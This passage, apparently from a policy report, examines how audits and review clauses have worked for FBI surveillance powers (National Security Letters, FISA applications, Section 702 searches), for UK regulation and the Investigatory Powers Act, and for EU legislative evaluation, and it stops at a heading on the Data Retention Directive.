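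The history of Section 215, the business-records power behind the NSA's telephone programme, suggests that audit findings had little to do with which powers Congress narrowed. The same 2006 law ordered audits of Section 215, and Fine reported no illegal use of it during 2006, the year the FISA court first approved the telephone programme, which an appeals court later found unlawful. But the Patriot Act version of Section 215 had an expiry date and lapsed in March 2020, so for most new investigations the FBI must again show specific facts linking the person to a foreign power. The looser standard for NSLs survived, even though the audits had found widespread misuse of them.

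The FBI now makes fewer requests than it did in the years the auditors examined, though still more than three times as many as in 2000.

| Year | Requests in NSLs |
|---|---|
| 2000 | about 8,500 |
| 2003 | 39,346 |
| 2004 | 56,507 |
| 2005 | 47,221 |
| 2006 | 49,425 |
| 2010 | 54,935 |
| 2011 | 46,648 |
| 2023 | 32,946 |
| 2024 | 37,267 |
| 2025 | 29,203 |

The 29,203 requests in 2025 came in 8,865 letters. In its annual letter to Congress, the Justice Department (2026) counted 7,519 requests about 1,962 US persons and 14,004 about foreigners. The other 7,680 asked only for subscriber details. Without those, about 35 per cent of requests were about US persons, compared with roughly 60 per cent in 2006.

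These figures are much fuller than the ones Congress received before the audits, but the FBI may still count one person twice if two letters spell the name differently. The auditors criticised this fault in 2007, and the department now discloses it in a footnote. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) found that the format of the published data had changed repeatedly, that some figures were available only in scanned documents, and that official sources sometimes disagreed. The published totals still do not show how many of the people whose records the FBI demanded were themselves under investigation.

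## Audits of FISA applications and of searches under Section 702

The FBI can issue an NSL without going to a judge, but it needs a court order for its most intrusive surveillance of Americans. To wiretap an American or search their home under FISA, it must show the FISA court probable cause to believe that the person is an agent of a foreign power. The judge hears only the government's side, and the target rarely gets a chance to challenge the order later. A mistake in the application will probably stay hidden unless somebody inside the government finds it.

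### The Woods Procedures

In November 2000 the FISA court raised concerns about errors in 75 FBI applications. The FBI, whose stated standard is that applications should be "scrupulously accurate", responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, named after the FBI lawyer who drafted them. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the agent in charge of a case must compile a file with a document supporting every factual claim in the application. If a claim comes from an informant, the agent must also check the description of the informant's reliability with the handler. A supervisor then compares the application with the file and signs a form. Orders against Americans last up to 90 days, and to renew one, the agent must verify every repeated claim again.

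The FBI fell far short of this standard when it investigated Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, and obtained four successive orders against him in 2016 and 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. The FBI had relied on reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and had overstated the reliability of his earlier work. Nobody had shown this description to Steele's handler, who later said he would not have approved it. The FBI kept using Steele's reports in renewals after his main source had contradicted them in interviews. It also failed to tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency. The Justice Department later concluded that at least two of the four orders had lacked probable cause.

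### Twenty-nine more applications

Horowitz's office then checked whether the Page case was unusual. Early in 2020 its auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications from the 3,399 the FBI had made over five years to surveil US persons. None of the 29 concerned Page. The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of them, and in three of those cases it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all 25 remaining files, averaging about 20 per application.

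The auditors published these early results on 30 March 2020, and four days later the FISA court ordered the Justice Department to say how many of the errors mattered. FBI lawyers rechecked all 29 applications, and the department eventually reported 209 errors to the court, about seven per application. It counted two of these as material in the summer and four by October. An error was material if it could influence the judge's decision on probable cause.

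| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | The application said the target supported a particular group, but the evidence showed support for a cause |
| Different from the source document | 93 | The target returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, according to the application, but from another continent, according to the file |
| Wrong date | 42 | November 2015 instead of July 2015 |
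| Typing error | 38 | "Will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document anywhere | 17 | The application attributed information to the target's relative, but the file showed only that an informant had passed it on |
| Wrong source named | 15 | The application credited public social media for information that came from an informant |

For another 209 claims, the auditors found no proper support in the Woods File, but the FBI later found that support elsewhere. (The two totals are the same by coincidence.) The FBI also searched for the files behind more than 7,000 applications made since January 2015. At least 183 of those files were missing or incomplete, including the four the auditors had failed to find.

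The FBI argued that most of the errors were trivial. It pointed out that reviewers had found fault with 64 of the roughly 2,651 factual claims in the first 14 applications, or 2.4 per cent, and thought only one error was material. The Justice Department concluded that none of the 209 errors had affected a finding of probable cause. One field office complained that it was being diverted into producing "picture perfect Woods binders" to support details that made no difference.

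The auditors replied that the FBI was playing down the problem. The FBI had publicly described 201 errors as non-material, mentioning misspellings and slightly wrong dates, but 124 of them were more serious than that. Field staff were also poor judges of their own mistakes. In 30 cases they said there was no error, but Justice Department lawyers found one and reported it to the court. One field office dismissed a problem as "subjective" and immaterial, but the lawyers later classified it as a material omission. The FBI depends on field offices to report inaccuracies, so their tolerance for small errors could hide larger ones.

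A harder objection to answer is that checking files cannot reveal what an agent left out. A Woods File contains evidence for the claims in an application, so every claim may be fully documented even if the agent omitted a fact that would help the target. Some of the worst failures in the Page case were omissions, and the auditors acknowledged that their review of the 29 applications did not search case files for contrary evidence. They did find one material omission, partly by luck, because the Woods File itself showed that the target had made certain remarks to provoke the police. In May 2020 Justice Department lawyers began separate "completeness" reviews to look for relevant information that an application has left out. These reviews take much longer and cover only a sample of applications.

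The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgement, so the results do not give an error rate for the FBI as a whole. But they show that the FBI's existing checks were weak. FBI and Justice Department lawyers had already reviewed some applications every year, after telling the field offices in advance which ones they would examine. In 34 of these reviews, the lawyers found about 390 problems and classified none as material. Nobody at the FBI had studied the results of these reviews for patterns.

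The audit made eight recommendations to the FBI and two to the Justice Department's National Security Division, whose lawyers submit the applications to the court. Both agreed to them, and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General closed five of the recommendations when it published the report in September 2021. One useful change had already taken effect that July, after a lawyer appointed to advise the FISA court said the FBI's first plans were insufficient. The agent who knows the case now swears to the truth of the application, which an official at headquarters used to do. As with NSLs, the legal standard for using the power stayed the same. But this time the auditors had help from a court that could demand answers within days, whereas a minister or agency head who receives a critical report seldom has to respond that quickly.

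### Searches for Americans' messages

The FISA court does not approve individual searches of Section 702 data, so there is no application to audit. The FBI receives only part of this data, covering about 3.7 per cent of targets in 2024. Its staff may search for an American's name or phone number if they have specific facts suggesting they will find foreign intelligence and the search is no broader than necessary.

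For years, many staff did not follow these rules. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), Justice Department lawyers noticed a growing number of violations from about 2016. Many came from "batch jobs", in which staff searched a long list of names under a single justification. In 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as staff applied them, violated both the statute and the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The FBI began requiring a written reason for each search but let staff choose one from a menu. Later violations included searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

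Software design made the problem worse. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so that no one would miss a threat. Some employees searched the data without realising it. In 2021 the Justice Department made the FBI reverse this default, and searches of Section 702 data fell steeply. The FISA court saw no other apparent explanation for the drop. That year the FBI also started requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches and replaced the menu of reasons for searching with a blank text box.

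When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, it put many of these rules into law and added others:

- A supervisor or lawyer must approve almost every search for an American in advance.
- Staff may not search only for evidence of an ordinary crime, with a few exceptions.
- The FBI's deputy director must personally approve searches for elected officials, candidates and journalists.
- The Justice Department had to check every search that the FBI labelled as concerning an American, until April 2026 at the latest.

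Congress also ordered the inspector general to review how well the FBI was complying. The report, published in October 2025, found a large improvement. Justice Department lawyers judged that 127 of about 9,089 searches for Americans in the first year of the new law, or 1.4 per cent, had broken the rules. Of those 127, 68 failed the basic legal standard, including 37 that were typing errors. In 18 cases, staff had too little reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence. Among the searches that the lawyers reviewed, the share failing the legal standard fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and then to less than 1 per cent.

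The auditors warned that one year was too short to show that the improvement would last. Their method was also weaker than in the NSL audits, when they examined the files and judged for themselves. This time they relied on Justice Department lawyers' decisions about individual searches. Those lawyers are independent of the FBI and have exposed many of its violations, but they represent the government in the FISA court.

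Another weakness was that the lawyers checked only some of the searches that the FBI had labelled as not concerning an American. In one set of 10,667, they found 64 that did concern Americans, 57 of which lacked the required approval. This is a small proportion, but a wrong label can keep a search out of both the approval process and the full audit.

### The FBI's internal auditors

The FBI has its own Office of Internal Auditing, which Attorney General William Barr authorised in 2020 after the Page report and years of search violations. The inspector general's staff thought its employees were diligent and competent, but there were too few of them. The unit responsible for national security had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen empty posts. Its managers had put forward candidates for some of these jobs before the government froze hiring in January 2025.

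In March 2025 the FBI told the office's staff that the office would become part of another division and would no longer be led by an assistant director, although Barr had specified that it should be. The head of the office resigned the next month, and an acting section chief took over. Half of the national security unit's staff worked under a contract that was due to end in 2026.

The Justice Department's legal duty to check every search for an American ended in April 2026. The department's Inspector General had recommended that it continue these checks voluntarily, partly because the internal auditors lacked the staff and expertise to take them over. The FBI said it would keep cooperating with such reviews. But the department can drop voluntary checks more easily than required ones, and the history of the FBI's searches gives little reason to rely on goodwill.

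### Choosing a baseline

The FBI counts its searches for Americans in years that run from December to November. The number has fallen so much that almost any claim about the latest figure depends on which earlier year it is compared with.

| Year ending in November | Searches for Americans | How the 2025 figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | 99 per cent lower |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | More than 99 per cent lower |
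| 2022 | 119,383 | 94 per cent lower |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 87 per cent lower |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 34 per cent higher |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* emphasised the increase, using an FBI letter to Congress. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that searches had "slightly increased", which understates a rise of about a third. Someone defending the FBI could also accurately say that searches had fallen by 87 per cent in two years.

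The 2023 figure is the better baseline for judging the reforms of 2024, because it covers the last full year before them. Using the 2021 figure would exaggerate the FBI's improvement, since batch jobs in a single investigation of foreign hackers caused most of that year's increase. The 2024 figure is more useful for judging whether the restraint lasts. The early signs are not especially good, but one increase from a very low level may not be the start of a trend.

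The 2024 law also explains only part of the decline. Searches had already fallen by more than half in 2023, and the biggest drop followed the change of default in 2021. Some FBI and Justice Department officials shared the privacy board staff's worry that the decline had gone too far, and blamed the paperwork and the risk of "FISA jail", a nickname for the penalties. But none of the staff who told the inspector general about running searches said they were reluctant to run them.

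In the first year of the new law, FBI staff labelled 1,075 of 9,089 searches (about 12 per cent) as "sensitive", a category that covers people such as politicians, journalists and religious leaders. A sensitive search is not necessarily an abuse, because a politician may be a target of foreign hackers rather than a suspect. But the number of these searches makes the deputy director's approval an important safeguard. Paul Abbate, deputy director until January 2025, told the auditors that he had refused several requests. His successor, Dan Bongino, declined to be interviewed. The FBI keeps no record of refused requests and rejected a recommendation to start one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the deputy director still refuses any.

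### Searches that nobody counted

The official totals also leave out searches that staff made with a filtering tool in the FBI's main database. Justice Department lawyers learned in August 2024 about the tool, which let staff open a foreign target's communications, choose someone who had been in contact with the target, and see that person's messages. This was effectively a search for that person, who might be an American, but the system did not record it as one or require the approval and written reason that the law called for.

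The lawyers informed the FISA court and had the FBI switch the tool off in early 2025. They thought most of these searches would probably have met the legal standard, because the tool only narrowed the results of an earlier search. But a good reason to read a foreigner's messages does not always justify picking out an American who wrote to them. Without records, nobody can check how often staff did this.

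The total of 5,518 for 2024 is therefore too low by an unknown amount, and the 98.6 per cent compliance rate covers only searches that the FBI recorded. Part of the apparent increase in 2025 could be due to better counting, because the FBI rebuilt the tool to log each use as a search and switched it back on later that year.

A second tool may also have left the 2025 figure incomplete. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a group that wants a warrant requirement, summarises press reports about a classified FISA court ruling of March 2026. The court reportedly found that the FBI was using another similar filter without following the 2024 rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools. If these reports are right, the department's lawyers had stopped one uncounted form of searching but accepted another, which would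 make the inspector general's review less reassuring because it relied on their judgement.

### The lapse of Section 702

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 was due to end in April 2026. Congress passed two short extensions that spring but could not agree on a longer one, and the law lapsed on 12 June. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) attributed the expiration to inaction in Congress.

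The surveillance continued anyway, because the FISA court had approved new certifications on 17 March 2026 and the law lets the government use certifications for their full year even if the statute expires. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) cites a 2008 precedent in which Yahoo refused to hand over data after an earlier law had lapsed, and the court ordered it to comply. A company that disobeys today faces fines of at least $250,000 a day.

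A sunset clause puts much less pressure on a government when existing orders outlive the law. The lapse of Section 702 did not stop any surveillance at first, unlike the lapse of the looser business-records power in 2020. To continue the surveillance after March 2027, the government will need a new law or another method.

The ruling that reportedly describes the second filtering tool is still secret. The American Prospect (2026) reported that in May 2026 a Senate committee asked the government to publish it within 15 days to inform the debate on renewal. By 24 September, the government had also missed a legal deadline to declassify it by almost two weeks, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accuses the administration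 of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued for the ruling. Its lawyers argue that the public has a particularly strong claim to read the court's order because it is now the only legal document that allows the programme to continue.

In November intelligence leaders and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. Some members wanted to do this through the annual defence bill, but by 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it. More than 25 civil society groups objected that using the defence bill would avoid a proper debate. Support for renewal crosses party lines. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress takes office.

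### The dismissal of inspectors general

Inspectors general have limited legal protection against dismissal. The President may remove one for almost any reason, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email with immediate effect.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. Unlike the privacy board's members, they could point to an explicit rule that the President had broken. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice and reasons. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors general, since he could give notice and remove them again a month later. The rule gives Congress a month to object, and is of little use if a President ignores it and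 the courts leave the dismissals in place.

Horowitz, who was not among those dismissed, left the Justice Department in 2025 to become inspector general for the Federal Reserve. An acting inspector general was leading his former office when it completed its review of the FBI's searches.

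## Review clauses in United Kingdom legislation

Outside auditors exposed the FBI's errors, but British governments usually leave the evaluation of a law to the department that runs it. They have made two main commitments to carry out such reviews, one for Acts of Parliament and one for regulations, the detailed rules ministers make under Acts.

Since 2008 governments have promised a memorandum on most Acts, normally three to five years after the Act passes. In it, the department explains what the Act was for, which parts are in force and how well it thinks the Act has worked. The department sends the memorandum to the House of Commons committee that monitors it, and the committee can hold an inquiry or do nothing. The promise is not legally binding. A few Acts contain their own review clause.

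Under section 28 of the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* (2015), a minister who regulates businesses or voluntary bodies must either include a review provision or publish a statement that a review is not appropriate. A typical provision, reprinted in Better Regulation's *Regulation 24 Review*, requires a first report within five years and further reports at least every five years. Among other things, the department must consider whether the rule's objectives are still appropriate and whether a less onerous rule could achieve them.

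Gibson and Kenche (2023), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, explain that ministers can usually skip the review if they expect the rule to cost or save business less than £5 million a year. They also describe the British approach as "once-and-you-are-done", although the standard wording provides for repeat reviews. Most police and surveillance powers fall outside the duty to review because they do not regulate business.

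### The carrier-bag charge

In October 2015 large shops in England had to start charging 5p for single-use plastic bags. The review of a rule like this should begin before the rule takes effect. The department's impact assessment, which forecasts costs and benefits, should include a monitoring plan that records a baseline and lists the data officials will collect. More than one in five of these plans are weak or very weak, according to Gibson and Kenche.

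As the deadline approaches, officials compare actual outcomes with the forecast and try to work out how much of the change the rule caused. They then recommend keeping, amending, replacing or repealing the rule. The Regulatory Policy Committee, a group of independent experts appointed by the government, rates whether the evidence supports the recommendation, but the minister makes the decision.

The bag charge had been in force for five years by October 2020. In February 2021, with no review finished, the government decided to double the charge to 10p and extend it to small shops. The department completed its review that May, and the RPC rated it not fit for purpose. Gibson, who chairs the RPC, and Kenche wrote that extending the charge first "defeated the whole point" of the review. The extension may well have been good policy, but ministers decided on it before evaluating how the charge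 had worked in large shops.

A review done in the right order can also lead to a wider rule. The environment department, Defra, reviewed the law on microchipping dogs and recommended extending it to cats, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Lack of government action could be leaving ineffective or out-of-date regulation* (2024). Owners in England have had to microchip their cats since June 2024.

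### How many reviews departments complete

Departments were neglecting reviews long before the 2015 Act. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, sampled regulations from 2005 for a House of Lords inquiry. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *What happened next?* reports that four years after the regulations were made, departments had fully reviewed only 29 per cent of them and had not evaluated 46 per cent at all. The National Audit Office's *The Business Impact Target* (2016) examined regulatory decisions from the 2010–15 Parliament that counted towards the government's target for cutting business costs. By June 2016, departments had evaluated only two of these decisions and had the results independently verified.

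Departments still missed many required reviews after the new legal duty took effect. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) report *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021), they completed 72 per cent on time between 2016 and 2018, but less than 40 per cent over the next two years, partly because of the pandemic. Even the 72 per cent may be too high, since the RPC received only 43 of the 80 reviews it expected during the 2015–17 Parliament. In 2022 a Lords committee found that nearly half of the instruments it considered had not received the review the law required (UK Parliament, *Why the government's impact assessment system is failing Parliament and the public*, 2022).

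The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Regulatory overview* (2018) reports that the Committee rated 77 per cent of the 43 reviews fit for purpose as first submitted.

| Outcome, 2015–17 | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Keep the regulation | 35 |
| Amend it | 6 |
| Replace it | 1 |
| Repeal it | 1 |

One repeal in 43 reviews does not prove that the reviews were too lenient. Most of the rules may have been working, and a department that dislikes a rule can repeal it without waiting for a review. But the sample was not representative, because departments tended to submit reviews of rules with smaller effects on business. The RPC never received a review of a change to workplace pensions that the government had expected to save business about £3.3 billion a year. The pensions legislation had no review clause, although there was some evidence that far fewer schemes than expected had used the change.

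Recommendations for change have since become more common. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) reported in 2024 that about a third of reviews made them, though it had seen only 30 reviews since December 2020. Departments do not necessarily act on them. The RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many reviews that made a well-supported case for amending a regulation but led to no action.

### When a department misses the deadline

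If a department misses its deadline, the regulation stays in force and nobody is penalised. Someone could ask a court to order the review, but Gibson and Kenche think few people have both the money and a reason to do so. Ministers can simply apologise. After the Office for Environmental Protection, an official watchdog, found that Defra had missed the deadline for 49 of its 56 reviews, Thérèse Coffey, then environment secretary, told Parliament that the failure was unacceptable and promised to deal with the backlog by the end of 2024. The other seven reviews were not yet due, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*.

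In April 2025, at the government's request, the RPC published a league table showing 85 overdue reviews, more than 40 per cent of them on transport. It also asked the heads of the eight worst departments to commit to catching up (Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025)). By December the total had fallen to 47, and it was still 47 the following May. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, put the total at 40 in late November.

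The league table probably helped, since the total fell sharply soon after departments were named. Defra, once among the worst, is now up to date. But new reviews keep falling due. The transport department completed seven of the nine reviews that were overdue in May 2026, but four more then became overdue. It first promised to finish by June 2025 and now promises March 2027. The Food Standards Agency made no progress on its six overdue reviews. Gibson still responds mainly by writing to the official in charge.

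The counts are uncertain. The government's own list, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026), covers subjects from honey to spaceflight and includes a warning that it is not definitive.

Australia does much better, with departments completing close to 100 per cent of required reviews, according to Gibson and Kenche. An official body publishes the names of those that are late, and the Prime Minister presses ministers to finish. But Australia also requires fewer reviews, mainly of rules with a substantial or widespread economic effect and of rules adopted without a proper impact assessment.

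An expiry date would put more pressure on departments than a review clause alone. From 2010 the coalition government combined a review within five years with expiry within seven, so a department that wanted to keep a rule had to review it. In 2022 ministers introduced a bill that applied a similar idea to all the EU law Britain had kept after Brexit. These laws would have expired by December 2023 unless ministers decided to keep them or extend the deadline. The government first counted about 2,400 laws and later nearly 4,000, far more than officials could properly review in time. In May 2023 ministers replaced the general expiry with a list of about 600 laws to revoke, almost all of them defunct or duplicated elsewhere. The threat of expiry was not credible because carrying it out would have caused so much disruption.

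### A new emphasis on costs

The government now values reviews mainly as a way to cut the cost of regulation. It wants to reduce businesses' administrative costs by a quarter, or £5.6 billion a year, by the end of this Parliament. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) checked the savings claimed under an earlier programme, but departments' own chief economists will check the savings claimed under this one. In June, the Public Accounts Committee criticised this arrangement in *Regulating for growth* (2026) and asked for independent validation.

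The RPC's own work has also shifted towards new proposals, which it now examines earlier. Only seven of the 77 documents it received in 2024–25 were reviews of existing rules, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (2025). In June 2026 it urged departments to make a named official or team responsible for every recommended change, with a timetable and a way to track progress, but departments can ignore this advice.

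In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) proposed a new Better Regulation Executive at the centre of government, with an external chair. They also want the government to publish, within a year, a baseline of what regulation costs, including the cost of the rules as well as the paperwork. This could make departments take reviews more seriously. However, a review that focuses on costs may miss scope creep. If a rule comes to require companies to hand over far more information about their customers, but software makes this cheap, a review of business costs could find an improvement.

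### The Investigatory Powers Act

A review clause in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the surveillance law that followed David Anderson's *A Question of Trust*, required the Home Secretary to report on how the Act was operating about six years after it passed. The Home Office, which was also responsible for some of the agencies that used the Act, published the report in February 2023. The report concluded that the Act had broadly worked, but that changes in technology and in threats to the country justified amending parts of it.

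The Home Secretary had already asked Anderson, by then a member of the House of Lords, to conduct an independent review of possible changes. He reported in June 2023 and supported most of what the agencies wanted, with conditions. In April 2024 Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act, which widened several powers or eased limits on them and added some safeguards.

| Subject | What changed in 2024 | Effect |
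|---|---|---|
| Large datasets about people who have little or no expectation of privacy in them | Once a judge has approved a category of dataset, an agency can authorise further datasets in that category itself | Eases a power |
| Internet connection records, which show the online services a device has contacted | The intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency can search for unknown people by looking at who used particular services | Widens a power |
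| Changes to companies' services | Ministers can require a company to tell them in advance about changes that could reduce access to data | Widens a power |
| Interception of MPs' messages | Another senior minister can give the required approval if the Prime Minister is unavailable | Eases a power |
| Datasets that other organisations hold | Agencies need a warrant, approved by a judge, to examine them where they are held | Adds a safeguard |
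| Journalists' confidential material obtained through bulk hacking | Agencies generally need independent approval before selecting it for examination | Adds a safeguard |
| Long-running notices to companies | Notices lapse after two years unless ministers renew them with a judge's approval | Adds a safeguard |

The safeguards were real, but the main purpose of the 2024 Act was to make surveillance easier. Anderson's review did not cover the whole Act. The government consulted separately on the changes to companies' duties, which Apple and other technology firms strongly opposed, so the most disputed part of the bill received the least scrutiny from an independent reviewer.

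This was an open expansion rather than scope creep. Ministers would probably have sought many of the changes without a review clause, since the agencies had practical complaints about the old law, but the clause gave the Home Office a set occasion to collect them. Reviewers examining how a surveillance law operates will hear a good deal from officials who find a warrant slow or a definition awkward, and much less from the people under surveillance, most of whom never find out about it.

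### Expressing support for a banned group

A smaller review, of a terrorism offence, relied even more on the people who use the power. In 2019 Parliament made it a crime to express an opinion supportive of a banned organisation while being reckless about whether listeners will be encouraged to support it. Previously, prosecutors had to prove that the speaker had invited support. In early 2025 a government review reported that prosecutors and police found the offence useful.

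This is some evidence that the offence filled a gap. But police and prosecutors will nearly always find an offence useful if it requires them to prove less, so a reviewer cannot tell from their view whether the offence is too wide. The reviewer would also need to know how many people police arrested and never charged, whether prosecutors could have used the older offence instead, and whether people stopped expressing lawful opinions. The last is very hard to measure, although interviews with campaigners and their lawyers would help.

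The review also came a few months before the ban on Palestine Action. After the ban, the wording of the offence was the same, but it now covered opinions about a domestic protest group with thousands of open sympathisers. Officials' experience up to early 2025 could not have shown how the offence would work in those conditions. A second review could compare arrests, charges and convictions before and after July 2025.

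## Evaluation of laws in the European Union

The European Commission proposes nearly all EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend and adopt them. The Commission also carries out most of the later evaluations, so, like a British department, it usually reviews rules that it designed itself. Its system is still more developed than most. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) looked at 32 countries and found that only 14 had clear responsibilities and guidelines for reviewing existing laws.

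Commission officials judge a law by whether it has been effective, efficient, relevant to current needs, consistent with other EU policies, and more useful than national action alone. None of these criteria directly concerns scope creep. An evaluator could raise it under relevance, but does not have to.

### The "evaluate first" rule and review clauses

In a policy paper, the European Commission (2013) promised to "evaluate first" by backing every significant proposal to revise a law with a robust evaluation of how the existing rules had performed. The British government did the opposite when it extended the carrier-bag charge before reviewing it. The EU rule is a commitment by the Commission to itself and is not binding. The three institutions also promised in a 2016 agreement to consider review clauses systematically, but that agreement is not binding either.

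A review clause in a law binds the Commission. The Court of Auditors examined 34 laws adopted between 2014 and 2016 in four policy areas and found review clauses in 32 of them. Only about two-thirds of the Commission's proposals had included a clause, so the legislators added many themselves, although some proposals amended laws that already had one.

The clauses were often vague. One might call for a "review of all elements" and another for a report on "implementation and impact", and the institutions had not agreed on what these terms meant. The deadlines were also inconsistent. One law required a full evaluation after three years, while another allowed ten years for a simpler report on implementation. Nine of the 34 laws did not require member states to collect data for the review.

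The auditors also studied 133 reviews due between 2013 and 2016. They could compare the timing of 85 with a legal deadline, and 69 of those were late. The average delay was just over a year across the sample and more than 16 months for full evaluations. Some of the delay came from member states that had been slow to apply the law or send data, but the Commission rarely explained this to the legislators.

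Even a review finished on time may not affect the next proposal. In November 2013 the Commission published a review of its rules for approving motor vehicles, in which it acknowledged that laboratory tests might understate emissions on real roads. It ignored this finding in its impact assessment for a new proposal on vehicle emissions, published two months later. The "Dieselgate" scandal broke in September 2015. If officials had heeded the review, they might not have discovered Volkswagen's cheating software, but they would have had an earlier reason to test cars on the road.

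### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments and of some of its evaluations. According to the European Commission, the Board has nine full-time members: a chair who is a Commission director-general, four other senior officials and four outside experts. They serve a single three-year term, which the Commission can extend by up to a year in exceptional circumstances. Members therefore need not worry about reappointment, unlike the British terrorism reviewer, though the officials among them may well expect to continue their careers at the Commission. The Court of Auditors took the number of negative opinions as a sign that the Board was independent in practice, but saw a risk in the Board's lack of a secretariat separate from the Commission's.

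The Board examines every draft impact assessment and every "fitness check", an evaluation of several related laws together. It examines only some evaluations of single laws, chosen according to their relevance and the Commission's political priorities. Reviews that the Commission does not classify as evaluations were outside the Board's remit when the auditors reported. They made up 84 of the 133 reviews in the auditors' sample.

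A negative opinion from the Board has different consequences for proposed and existing laws. If the Board rejects an impact assessment, officials must normally revise and resubmit it before the proposal can proceed. After a second rejection, only one of the Commission's vice-presidents can ask the commissioners to go ahead anyway. If the Board rejects an evaluation, the department can still publish it and need not resubmit it. This makes some sense because a veto could delay reviews that are already late or keep their findings from the public. But it also lets a department that wants to keep a law publish a weak defence of it without satisfying the Board.

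The Board can improve an evaluation even though it cannot veto one. In April 2016 it told officials that a draft fitness check of two nature conservation directives needed significant improvement, including a better explanation of why the directives were fit for purpose. The final version had an annex describing how the officials had dealt with each criticism.

More recent evaluations have had similar faults. According to Regelrådet (2025), a Swedish body that scrutinises regulation, the Board has complained that many evaluations rely too heavily on the opinions of small, self-selected groups, and that the evaluations' conclusions often do not match the evidence.

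### How many laws the Commission evaluates, and how well

*Closing the regulatory cycle?* (Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, 2016) is the largest early study of the system. It covers 216 Commission evaluations of EU laws, published between 2000 and 2012. It also found that by the end of 2012 the Commission had evaluated 33 per cent of the major laws adopted in 2000–02, so about two-thirds had gone at least ten years without an evaluation.

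Van Voorst (2015), in *Ex-post evaluation by the European Commission*, gives the study's findings on quality:

| Feature | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contained clear recommendations | 76 per cent |
| Used a mix of research methods | 65 per cent |
| Examined the law's effects on society | 52 per cent |
| Gave enough information for someone to repeat the study | 29 per cent |
| Justified the choice of methods | 15 per cent |

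The evaluations were thus better at recommending action than at showing why readers should trust the recommendations. Nearly half examined only whether governments had applied and enforced the law, so they could not show whether it had worked. These figures predate the Board and the stricter guidelines of 2015, so they describe the system's starting point better than its present quality.

The Commission mostly evaluated laws because it was required to. Mastenbroek and colleagues point out that it may have reason to avoid evaluating a law it wants to keep, since an evaluation can lead to repeal. This makes review clauses more valuable, despite their poor drafting. Van Voorst's later dissertation, *Ex-post legislative evaluations in the European Commission* (2018), recommends more review clauses, more evaluation staff, and reports that arrive in time to be useful.

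Van Golen and van Voorst (2017) studied whether evaluations influence later proposals. They compared 309 evaluations from 2000–14 with 225 impact assessments for updates to existing laws. Only 33 of the impact assessments used an evaluation, and only ten evaluations checked whether the predictions in an impact assessment had come true. An evaluation could influence a new proposal only if it was finished before work on the proposal began.

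The Commission seems to have improved since then. According to Board figures cited by the Court of Auditors, the share of impact assessments that respected the "evaluate first" principle rose from 50 per cent in 2016 to 75 per cent in 2017. But the two sets of figures measure different things, because an impact assessment can refer to an evaluation without relying on it. The Commission also sometimes writes the evaluation and the impact assessment at the same time. The auditors saw this as a risk to the evaluation's independence, since officials may already know what they want to propose.

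Legislators make little use of the reviews they order. Within six months of publication, Parliament had reacted to 17 of the 77 reports in the auditors' sample and the Council to 27, although some members may have used them later. A separate study of 220 evaluations, described by van Voorst, found that Parliament had used only 34 to hold the Commission to account, mostly where the law was already controversial. If a law's scope widens without controversy, Parliament is therefore unlikely to pay much attention, even if an evaluation describes the change.

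### The Data Retention Directive

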